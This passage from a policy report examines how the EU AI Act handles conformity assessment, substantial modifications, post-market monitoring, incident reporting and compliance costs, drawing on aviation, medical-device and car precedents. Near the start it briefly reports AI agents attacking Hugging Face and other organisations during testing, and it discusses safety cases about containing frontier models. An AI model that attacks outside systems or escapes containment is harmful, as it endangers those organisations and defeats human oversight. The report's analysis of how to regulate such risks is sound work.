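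The main technical objection is that AI has no equivalent of a valve's failure rate. Aviation regulators have a related problem with ordinary software. They usually do not assign it a probability of failure, and instead require stricter development and testing for more critical programs. For the most critical, tests must show that each condition in the code can affect the program's decisions as intended. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and no comparable test shows that an evaluator has covered everything important. Any figure for the annual risk of a catastrophe from a frontier model would therefore be mostly a guess.

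A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case that should have identified the fire hazard. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers have a similar temptation to assume their model is safe, since they have already spent a great deal on it when they write the safety case. The regulator would need enough expertise to challenge them, as the Boeing 737 MAX also showed. The AI Office would find this difficult with a few dozen specialists.

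The timing of the decision also matters. A plane endangers passengers once it flies, so it makes sense to certify it before commercial service. But the AI agents attacked Hugging Face and other organisations during testing, when a rule on public release would not have applied. Nuclear regulation is a better model here because it has several points at which work must stop. An AI regulator could require a short safety case before a developer gives a new model internet access or lets it work unsupervised inside the company, and a fuller one before release.

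These objections are strong against a numerical licensing system for AI today, but much weaker against requiring developers to submit a written safety case for the few most capable models. The regulator could ask for evidence for particular claims, such as those about how the developer contains the model and what would happen if containment failed, without requiring an estimate of total risk. Independent evaluators would need enough access to look for mistakes. The regulator should gain the power to refuse permission only when it has the staff to read each case critically, because routine approval could give an unsafe model more credibility than it has now.

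## What happens when an assessed system changes or fails

A lift that passes its final inspection will have the same motor, cables and brakes a year later. The parts wear slowly and in ways engineers understand, so an inspector can later compare each one with the original design. Software doesn't wear out, but its provider can replace it overnight. Even unchanged software can perform worse if the people it is used on change.

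### Why an assessment goes out of date

Suppose the call-centre hiring software agrees with experienced recruiters on 90 per cent of applicants who have worked in a call centre before, and on 70 per cent of those who have not. Four in five applicants in the provider's test data have such experience, so overall agreement is 86 per cent, just above the provider's minimum of 85. An employer in a town where only two in five applicants have that experience gets 78 per cent from the same program. The figure can also fall over time at one employer, for instance if applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot and the phrases the model learned to score highly appear in every application.

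In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays. The developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers measured 0.63, and the program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that relied on the developer's figures would still have greatly overestimated how well the program worked.

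### Substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose. The duty applies even if only the current customer will keep using the system. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and must carry out the assessment.

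*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, summarizes a similar test in product law. A change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect, so a second assessment can reuse much of the first file.

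The word "affected" is hard to apply to AI because it sets no minimum size. Almost any retraining shifts a model's accuracy a little, and on a strict reading each shift could require a new assessment. CERRE wants the AI Office to publish criteria and lists of examples, as medical device authorities have done for software changes. *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the subject, which it was still preparing in June 2026.

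Providers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planning changes in advance. If a system continues to learn after sale, Article 43(4) does not treat changes as substantial modifications when the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Providers should also be able to plan releases of models that they retrain in-house. Such a model may not count as one that "continues to learn", but the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change planned in the initial assessment.

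### A hiring model retrained every quarter

The call-centre company wants to retrain its model every quarter on the previous twelve months of applications. In its initial assessment, it commits to using the same kinds of data and ranking applicants for the same jobs. It also commits to keeping customers on the old version unless the new one matches the recruiters' judgements in at least 85 per cent of cases and its error rates for women and men differ by no more than three percentage points.

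| Change | Within the original assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining: 87% agreement, gap of two points | Yes | Planned, and within both limits |
| Retraining: 88% agreement, gap of five points | No | More accurate overall, but over the limit for unequal errors |
| An employer lowers the score needed for the shortlist | Depends | Yes, if the company tested that range of settings |
| The company offers the software for all office jobs | Unclear | It still ranks job applicants, but the company tested it only for call centres |
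| The company adds analysis of video interviews | No | New function and new kind of data |
| An employer uses it to choose staff for promotion | No | New purpose, for which the employer becomes the provider |

Several of these cases come from CERRE, which considers it particularly unclear how far a provider can widen a system's purpose within a single listed use, as in the office jobs example.

In the second row, much depends on the provider. It should keep the old version, but it could instead carry out a new assessment with a limit of six points rather than three. Under internal control, nobody outside the company has to agree. The provider also decides how much its original plan covers, which CERRE describes as a strategic choice. A plan to "retrain on relevant data and improve the model as needed" would cover almost any change. Once an authority had read the file, it could reasonably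 reject that plan because it contains no test of continued compliance.

Small changes can also add up. If the plan allowed each version to be one point less accurate than the last, agreement could fall from 87 to 79 per cent in two years without any update breaking the rule. The limits should therefore be set against the original assessment, not the previous version. CERRE, which otherwise wants routine updates left alone, suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra work. Certificates from notified bodies already force such a check, because they expire after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products. A declaration under internal control has no expiry date, so a periodic check would be most useful for hiring tools and other systems that providers assess themselves.

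### When a supplier changes the underlying model

Many providers build their products on a general-purpose model that another company runs on its own servers. That supplier can replace the model while the products are in use, whereas a brake supplier cannot remotely replace the brakes in cars already on the road. After such a change, a call-centre company's hiring software may rank people differently the next morning, even though the company has not changed its own code.

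The call-centre company remains responsible for the hiring software. It has to find out whether the new model affects compliance and whether the original assessment covered such a replacement. A careful company would specify a fixed version of the model in its contract and run its full set of tests before moving to the next one. That gives it time, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the company must then move to a newer one or find another supplier.

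Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the two companies on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers of general-purpose models have this duty even if they release the model under an open-source licence, and they must also keep their documentation for customers up to date. But the Act sets no notice period for a new version, and CERRE found little in it on how companies in the chain should tell each other about changes. A small software firm will have trouble negotiating three months' notice from a supplier with millions of customers. The AI Office may recommend template contract terms for some supplies, but the paragraph that allows this mentions only tools, services, components and processes, not models.

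A change to one finished product can also affect another. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation is for each patient. A second system, from another company, uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward after the operation. The first provider retrains its system on data from more patients, as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may miss patients it would have caught before. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The Act addresses this problem directly only by requiring providers, when they monitor their system in use, to analyse its interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

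### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to impose a standard template for this plan, but the European Union dropped that requirement to give companies more flexibility. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

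Deployers supply much of the information. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think normal use of the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority.

For the fracture software, this can work well, because a later scan or a second doctor often reveals a missed fracture. It is much harder for a hiring tool, because the employer learns how well the people it hired perform but never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. If the software wrongly rejects women with career breaks, ordinary performance data will not show it. To detect the error, the provider would have to give recruiters a random sample of rejected applications to review without the scores. The Act does not specifically require this review,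 but the guidance could recommend it.

### Reporting serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. In practice, this duty starts in December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk until then. The deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Report at the latest within |
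|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities. This matters for software because a hasty update can overwrite the faulty version. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

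The deadlines for reporting serious incidents closely follow those for medical devices, where an incident is usually a single event affecting a particular patient on a known date. Discrimination by a hiring tool counts as a serious incident if it breaches equality law, but because it is a pattern in thousands of decisions, it is hard to name the day on which the company "became aware" of it. For example, a data analyst may suspect a problem in March and confirm it in June. If the discrimination harms people in several countries, it may count as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days instead of fifteen.

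The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form on serious AI incidents in September 2025. The Act is meant to avoid double reporting, so the maker of the fracture software reports injuries under device law and only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft treats financial companies the same way. A bank would report discriminatory loan decisions under the AI Act but computer failures under financial law.

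### What authorities can do

A market surveillance authority can demand the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Equality bodies and similar institutions can ask the authority to organise tests of a system when the documents are not enough to determine whether it breaches people's rights. Anyone can submit a complaint, and people affected by a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system can demand an explanation from the deployer, which may give them grounds for a complaint.

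If the authority reruns the hiring software's tests and finds a nine-point gap between women and men, it can order the company to correct the software, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within no more than 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can impose a national ban, which the rest of the EU must follow unless another country or the Commission objects within three months. Recalling software can mean disabling it. A provider that runs its product online can do this in minutes, but disabling copies on customers' computers takes longer. As with other products, an authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

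Three weeks is very little time to retrain and properly test a model, so many companies would probably have to switch off the faulty function first. The correction also helps only future applicants. A car recall repairs the brakes for every owner, but the Act does not require anyone to reconsider the women the software has already rejected, who would have to rely on discrimination law.

The procedure is slower when the AI Office is responsible, for instance when one company built both the model and the system. A national authority that suspects a breach must then ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Under the text consolidated by Osborne Clarke, once the office acts, it can order a company to preserve documents and can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company complies.

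### The grace period for systems already on sale

If a type of system is already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply, Article 111(2) exempts it, including units sold later, until its design changes significantly. EU product law normally applies to each item separately, so without the Digital Omnibus's clarification, a company could have needed an assessment for a copy it sold on 3 December 2027 but not for an identical copy sold two days earlier. The European Union said it wanted to give providers more time and make the rules clearer for systems already on sale. This makes some sense, especially for makers of physical products, who would otherwise have to interrupt a production run.

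The objection is that the exemption rewards companies for selling early and then changing as little as possible. A provider that knows its hiring tool treats women unfairly can keep selling it to private employers without an assessment, but may lose the exemption if it redesigns the tool to fix this. The article's literal wording also exempts these systems from monitoring and incident reporting, so authorities will know least about the oldest systems. The bans in Article 5 still apply, as do data protection and discrimination law.

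Device law shows that legislators could have limited the damage. Manufacturers of older medical devices have a similar exemption, but it ends in 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, and they have had to follow the newer rules on monitoring and incident reports since 2021. The AI Act's exemption ends only for systems intended for public authorities, in August 2030. Setting an end date for systems intended for private users and requiring incident reports immediately would have cost providers much less than a full assessment.

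It is also unclear whether retraining counts as a change of "design", because it may change the program's decisions considerably while leaving its structure the same. If authorities treat retraining as harmless, a tool could go unassessed for many years while effectively becoming a different product.

### Planned changes to American medical devices

In the United States, the maker of an authorised medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a statute has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

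- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria, and deliver the update to users.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

A plan for the fracture software might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new brands of X-ray machine, as long as the software still finds at least 95 per cent of fractures in an independent set of images. The plan could not allow the software to start looking for tumours, because the device must keep its intended use.

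In February 2020, the FDA authorised one of the first devices with such a plan, a Caption Health program that guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. By 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, but only a small minority had a plan. Public summaries describe the changes a manufacturer may make, but there is no public record of which updates the manufacturer made or how they performed. The plans have proved workable, but it is too early to say whether they make devices safer.

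### Software updates in cars

UN Regulation No 156 on software updates has applied to new car models in the EU since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. An approval authority checks the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate valid for three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything covered by the car's type approval. A new music app only has to be recorded, but a change to how strongly the lane assistance steers may require an extension of the approval. An identification number shows which approved software a car has. If an update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.

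American manufacturers can update the software in cars without approval, and regulators also use these updates to correct defects. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an over-the-air update because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, after further crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had been enough. The correction had gone out quickly, but the agency still needed data from the road to find out whether it worked.

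### Continuing airworthiness

Aviation agencies supervise an aircraft type for as long as it flies. The manufacturer must collect reports of failures and tell the agency about any failure that could endanger safety. If the agency finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to everyone who operates the type. Airlines keep records of the parts and software in each aircraft, so they know which aircraft the directive covers.

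In October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost height and several passengers were injured. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer that ran a particular software version. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to correct affected aircraft before their next normal flight. About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the correction, which for most meant returning to an earlier version of the software. Three days later, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed it.

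The system depends on the agency's willingness to act. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA issued a directive on how pilots should respond to a false activation of MCAS, but left the software in place. That December, the agency estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

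### What the AI Act lacks

The AI Act is closest to the FDA's model, because both let a company settle future changes at the first assessment. The resemblance is strong for the stadium cameras, because a notified body reads the plan and can object to it, but weaker for the hiring software, because the company approves its own plan. The Act also requires less detail than the FDA recommends. A company must describe the changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant, but it doesn't need a separate protocol with pass marks for each update. The Commission could recommend such a protocol in its guidelines on substantial modification without changing the law.

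An authority that wanted to issue something like an airworthiness directive would also struggle to find the system's users. The EU database lists public bodies that use high-risk systems, but not private employers, so the authority would depend on the provider's list of customers. It might also be unable to examine the right version. If a woman complains in September about a rejection in March, the authority needs to test the model that scored her in March, which the company may have replaced twice by then. The Act requires providers to keep their documentation for ten years, but does not expressly require them to keep old models. Storing a copy of each released version would cost most providers little and would let an authority repeat the decision.

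## Costs, delays and effects on safety

No company has yet had to put a high-risk AI system through the AI Act's conformity assessment, so all published cost figures are forecasts. The longer record for medical devices and consumer goods includes measurements of delays, recalls and failed tests.

### What assessment may cost a provider

Most of the forecasts are based on the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The researchers took a hypothetical average AI system worth €170,000 and estimated that the tasks created by five of the planned requirements would take 343 hours at €32 an hour. Adding security tests, extra data and a fifth of an employee's time brought the total to €29,277 a year, or 17 per cent of the system's value. Allowing for work that companies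 already do reduced it to about €18,600.

Most experts at a workshop for the study considered a wage of €32 too low for AI specialists. Doubling it would raise the €29,277 to about €53,000.

In 2021 the Commission used a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, according to a cost table published with the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission left out accuracy tests, which it expected any competent company to run anyway, and human oversight, which it treated as a cost to the deployer of €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the draft a negative opinion.

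Neither figure includes the quality management system (QMS), which can cost far more than the work on a single product. The study estimated these one-off costs for a company with 100 employees, one AI product and no existing QMS:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up and documenting the QMS, and training staff | €84,900–164,900 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 |
| Documentation for the product | €10,000–30,000 |
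| Outside audits and review | €68,100–105,150 |
| Total | €193,000–330,050 |

Keeping the system up to date would cost another €71,400 a year. These numbers come largely from one expert on medical software, Koen Cobbaert of Philips. Six of the eleven workshop participants who answered a questionnaire found them the most realistic. A company that already had a quality management system (QMS) would pay €117,750 to €174,800 at the start.

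If the maker of the call-centre hiring software had no quality management system (QMS), it could avoid paying for outside audits and review by using internal control, but would still spend about €125,000 to €225,000. On these estimates, using a notified body would raise the cost by roughly half compared with self-assessment. The increase is substantial for a small firm, but most of the expense comes from the requirements themselves. For comparison, lift companies interviewed for an earlier EU evaluation reported paying a notified body €25,000 to €30,000 for its review.

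### Disputed totals

The most widely quoted total, more than €30 billion by 2025, comes from the Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), which used other researchers' work. Those researchers objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had apparently applied their 17 per cent cost estimate to all AI investment in Europe. They had assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk and that companies already did some of the required work. On those assumptions, their highest forecasts for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €2.4 billion.

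CEPS was less convincing when it disputed the Center's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business. It said the Center had probably added the set-up cost to a year's maintenance, but CEPS's own study does the same and reaches €401,450. The figure is fair for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system (QMS), but misleading for one that already has a QMS. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff had left out the cost of a QMS because they believed most AI companies already had one.

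The share of systems that count as high-risk affects the total even more. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) compare the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 per cent with figures of at least 18 per cent from a study of 106 systems and 33 per cent from a survey of 113 AI companies. None of these figures is a count of systems on sale. If a third of systems were high-risk instead of a tenth, the total would more than triple.

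A newer estimate of the cost is €300,000 a year per company, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* attributes this estimate to the German AI Association, which published the study by Kilian and colleagues. That study drew on interviews with 23 providers, so the figure reflects what companies expected to pay. It cannot apply to every provider, because most systems listed in Annex III need no certificate.

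### The forecast savings from the 2026 amendments

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, it forecast savings of €297 million to €433 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows how it calculated them:

| Proposed change | Saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
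| Delay the high-risk rules until standards or other aids exist | €68–204 million | Missing standards raise costs by 34% |
| Give the AI Office more supervision | €3.7 million | Public authorities need 62 fewer staff |
| Simplify documents for medium-sized companies | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
| End registration of exempt systems | €148,500 | 1,485 companies save €100 each |

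The largest forecast saving depends on a guess of €1,000 per company and on a proposed change that legislators did not adopt. A&O Shearman's *EU digital omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law kept a revised duty on AI literacy and a shorter form of registration for exempt systems. The forecast therefore cannot be used to estimate what the adopted law saves.

The 34 per cent comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the AI Act early. The survey had 44 responses, but the published percentages are possible only if this question had 15 or 30 answers. Two-fifths of those who answered could not give a figure, and the average is 34 per cent only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises it to about 57 per cent, so the Commission may have understated what these companies expected, though the group is too small to show much about companies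 in general. The saving would also end once the standards were ready.

The European Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. Its staff document, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), called the amendments technical and saw no alternative policies worth comparing. Niestadt (2026), in a European Parliament briefing also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that not all stakeholders agreed. The staff document acknowledges that a delay could postpone benefits for fundamental rights and considers this proportionate, but does not estimate the value of those benefits. It includes a hiring software company's savings from the delay but leaves out possible losses to rejected applicants. The figure of €5 billion by 2029 in the Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) covers a much wider package of digital laws.

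### The certification backlog for medical devices

The EU's 2017 reform of medical device law shows what can happen when stricter rules take effect before the assessors are ready. Every notified body had to apply for a new designation, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for years. Before the PIP scandal, EU countries had designated roughly 80 notified bodies for devices. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, 20 had the new designation, and about 50 had it by 2025.

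Notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022, according to a Commission survey. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. Manufacturers caused some of the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files.

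In March 2023, legislators gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for the riskiest older devices and until the end of 2028 for the others, provided they applied in time. This prevented a sudden shortage but also rewarded companies that had waited. Later surveys showed many more certificates, though applications still far outnumbered them.

It is much harder to say how many products the reform drove off the market, because the EU had no complete public register of devices on sale for most of this period and companies also drop products for ordinary commercial reasons. Paediatric cardiologists warned that they were losing specialised equipment, such as balloon catheters for newborns with heart defects, because sales were too small to justify a new certificate. In MedTech Europe's 2022 survey, about half the companies said they were giving the EU lower priority as the place to seek first approval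 for new devices. Some of the products lost may have been unsafe or had good substitutes.

AI shares several of these conditions: late designation, a shortage of qualified assessors, unfinished standards and postponed deadlines. The overall queue should be shorter, because providers of hiring tools and most other listed systems assess themselves, and because older AI systems don't have certificates that all expire within the same few months. The risk of a backlog is greatest for biometric systems and for AI in products such as the fracture software, whose assessors are already busy with other devices.

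### Recalls and safety alerts

Before the reform, many new devices reached patients in Europe earlier than in the United States because European rules generally required less clinical evidence. A 2016 study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues compared 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE marking between 2005 and 2010.

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
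|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 (27%) | 11 (14%) |

After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but its size was very uncertain.

This is probably the most useful comparison of the two systems, but it cannot prove that American assessment made devices safer. Companies chose where to apply first, and may have taken riskier designs to Europe because they expected trouble with the FDA. In the EU group, 103 devices had no American approval. Alerts are also an imperfect measure of injuries, because a company that watches its product closely may issue more alerts and harm fewer patients.

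American data can also mislead when taken alone. In 2011, Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Of the recalled devices, 80 had reached the market through 510(k), the lighter route, and 21 through premarket approval. Dangerous devices can therefore pass the lighter procedure, but these counts are not evidence that such devices fail more often, because far more devices use 510(k).

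A 2025 study of 950 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, 43 per cent of which came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. This supports asking for clinical tests before sale, but companies that skip validation may also be less careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

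### Tests of self-declared products

Market surveillance authorities often find faults in products that manufacturers have declared compliant. In 2017, the Commission reported that authorities had found breaches of EU rules on safety or consumer information in 32 per cent of the toys they inspected, 40 per cent of the protective equipment, 47 per cent of the construction products and 58 per cent of the electronics.

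These shares are a poor guide to the average product on sale, because inspectors look for suspicious goods and count a missing address as a breach, just as they do a dangerous wire. The categories also mix assessment procedures. Some protective equipment must be assessed by a notified body, so the 40 per cent is not a failure rate for self-assessment.

Surveys by an international association of testing companies, now called the TIC Council, found safety-critical faults in about 17 per cent of household electrical products whose manufacturers had declared conformity themselves, and in less than 1 per cent of those with third-party certification. The association's members sell certification, so they have an interest in this result. Manufacturers that pay for certification may also be better established and use better parts, so certification may not have caused the whole difference.

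Some sellers ignore the rules. In 2024, Toy Industries of Europe, which represents established manufacturers, reported that 80 per cent of more than 100 toys it had bought from little-known sellers on online marketplaces failed safety tests. A stricter assessment procedure would not stop sellers who already skip the easy one. To stop them, authorities have to check the marketplaces and remove the products.

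### Large firms and small firms

Estimates in the Commission's cost study support the claim that assessment favours large firms. The study treats half of most set-up costs as fixed, regardless of company size. For a company without a quality management system (QMS), the estimated first-year cost is €177,000 to €252,000 with ten employees and €264,000 to €401,000 with 100. The smaller company would therefore pay about six or seven times as much per employee. This result depends on the assumed split between fixed and variable costs, and the amended Act now lets small companies simplify parts of the QMS.

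Kilian and colleagues put the price of a technical standard at €100 to €300, so buying all 35 or so that the committee had planned could cost up to about €10,000. They also argue that large companies have a head start in understanding and applying the standards because they are strongly represented on the committees.

The best measurements come from American medical devices. Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA waited about 34 per cent longer for approval than the next company with a similar device. Small firms were less likely to go first. Much of the extra wait seemed to come from uncertainty about what evidence the agency required, which suggests that clear standards can help small firms even if they don't make the requirements easier. But Stern studied government approval, so her figure should not be applied to a company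 that assesses its own hiring software.

### Trust and adoption

The Commission expects the AI Act to increase trust in AI and therefore its use. Niestadt's briefing shows that some researchers expect the rules to slow innovation, while others expect legal clarity and public trust to encourage it. Most of this debate is about possible future effects.

In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a certification label for AI. The label made participants more willing to trust and use AI in the situations described to them, but they did not have to choose or pay for a real product. A label could also have this effect if the audit behind it were poor, and the added trust is only useful if the certified systems are better.

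Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) studied what buyers did, using data on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. In Europe, where stents reached hospitals with less testing, doctors' use of a new model changed as they gained experience with it. Grennan and Town did not see this pattern in the United States, where doctors already had more information from trials. They estimated from a model that American requirements came close to the best balance between information and delay, and that Europe would gain from more testing before sale. This is good evidence that informative tests affect adoption, at least among expert buyers. Employers learn much less about hiring software from a CE marking alone than cardiologists learn about a stent from reading a trial.

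### How to measure the effect on harm

Researchers know little about how AI assessments affect harm, most obviously because the EU's high-risk rules have not started. New York's hiring law is in force, but so few employers published audits that researchers could hardly compare audited tools with others. Incident reports alone will not solve the problem. They may rise after December 2027 simply because companies have to file them, and researchers cannot calculate an incident rate without knowing how often people use each system.

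Researchers could start testing hiring tools before the rules apply. They could send each tool thousands of pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year career break, and measure the difference in scores. This avoids arguments about who is qualified. They would repeat the test in 2028 and 2029 with new CVs, so that companies could not tune their software to the old ones.

If hiring tools began to penalize irrelevant gaps in people's records less, that would not prove that assessment worked, because the models might have improved anyway. Researchers would need a comparison group, such as software that ranks tenants for private landlords, which probably falls outside the high-risk list. If the penalty shrank much more in hiring tools than in tenant-ranking software, the law would be a plausible cause, although the comparison would be imperfect because the two markets differ. Researchers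 would also have to separate out older hiring tools that are still exempt.

A randomised trial would show the effect of outside checks more clearly. Authorities cannot examine every technical file in the first year, so they could draw lots to choose which providers to examine first. All providers would still have to obey the law. A year later, independent testers would run the same secret CVs through both groups' tools, much as engineers repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. If 40 per cent of unexamined tools and 20 per cent of examined ones exceeded a set limit for unequal scores, a trial with about 80 providers in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

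Such a trial would measure what examination by an authority adds to self-assessment, not the effect of the whole Act. It would also need data from employers, because a biased score harms an applicant only if it affects who gets an interview. The method would not work for catastrophic harm from frontier models, because the developers are too few and the events too rare. Researchers could at most measure intermediate results, such as whether outside evaluators find dangerous weaknesses that the developer missed and whether the developer fixes them before release.
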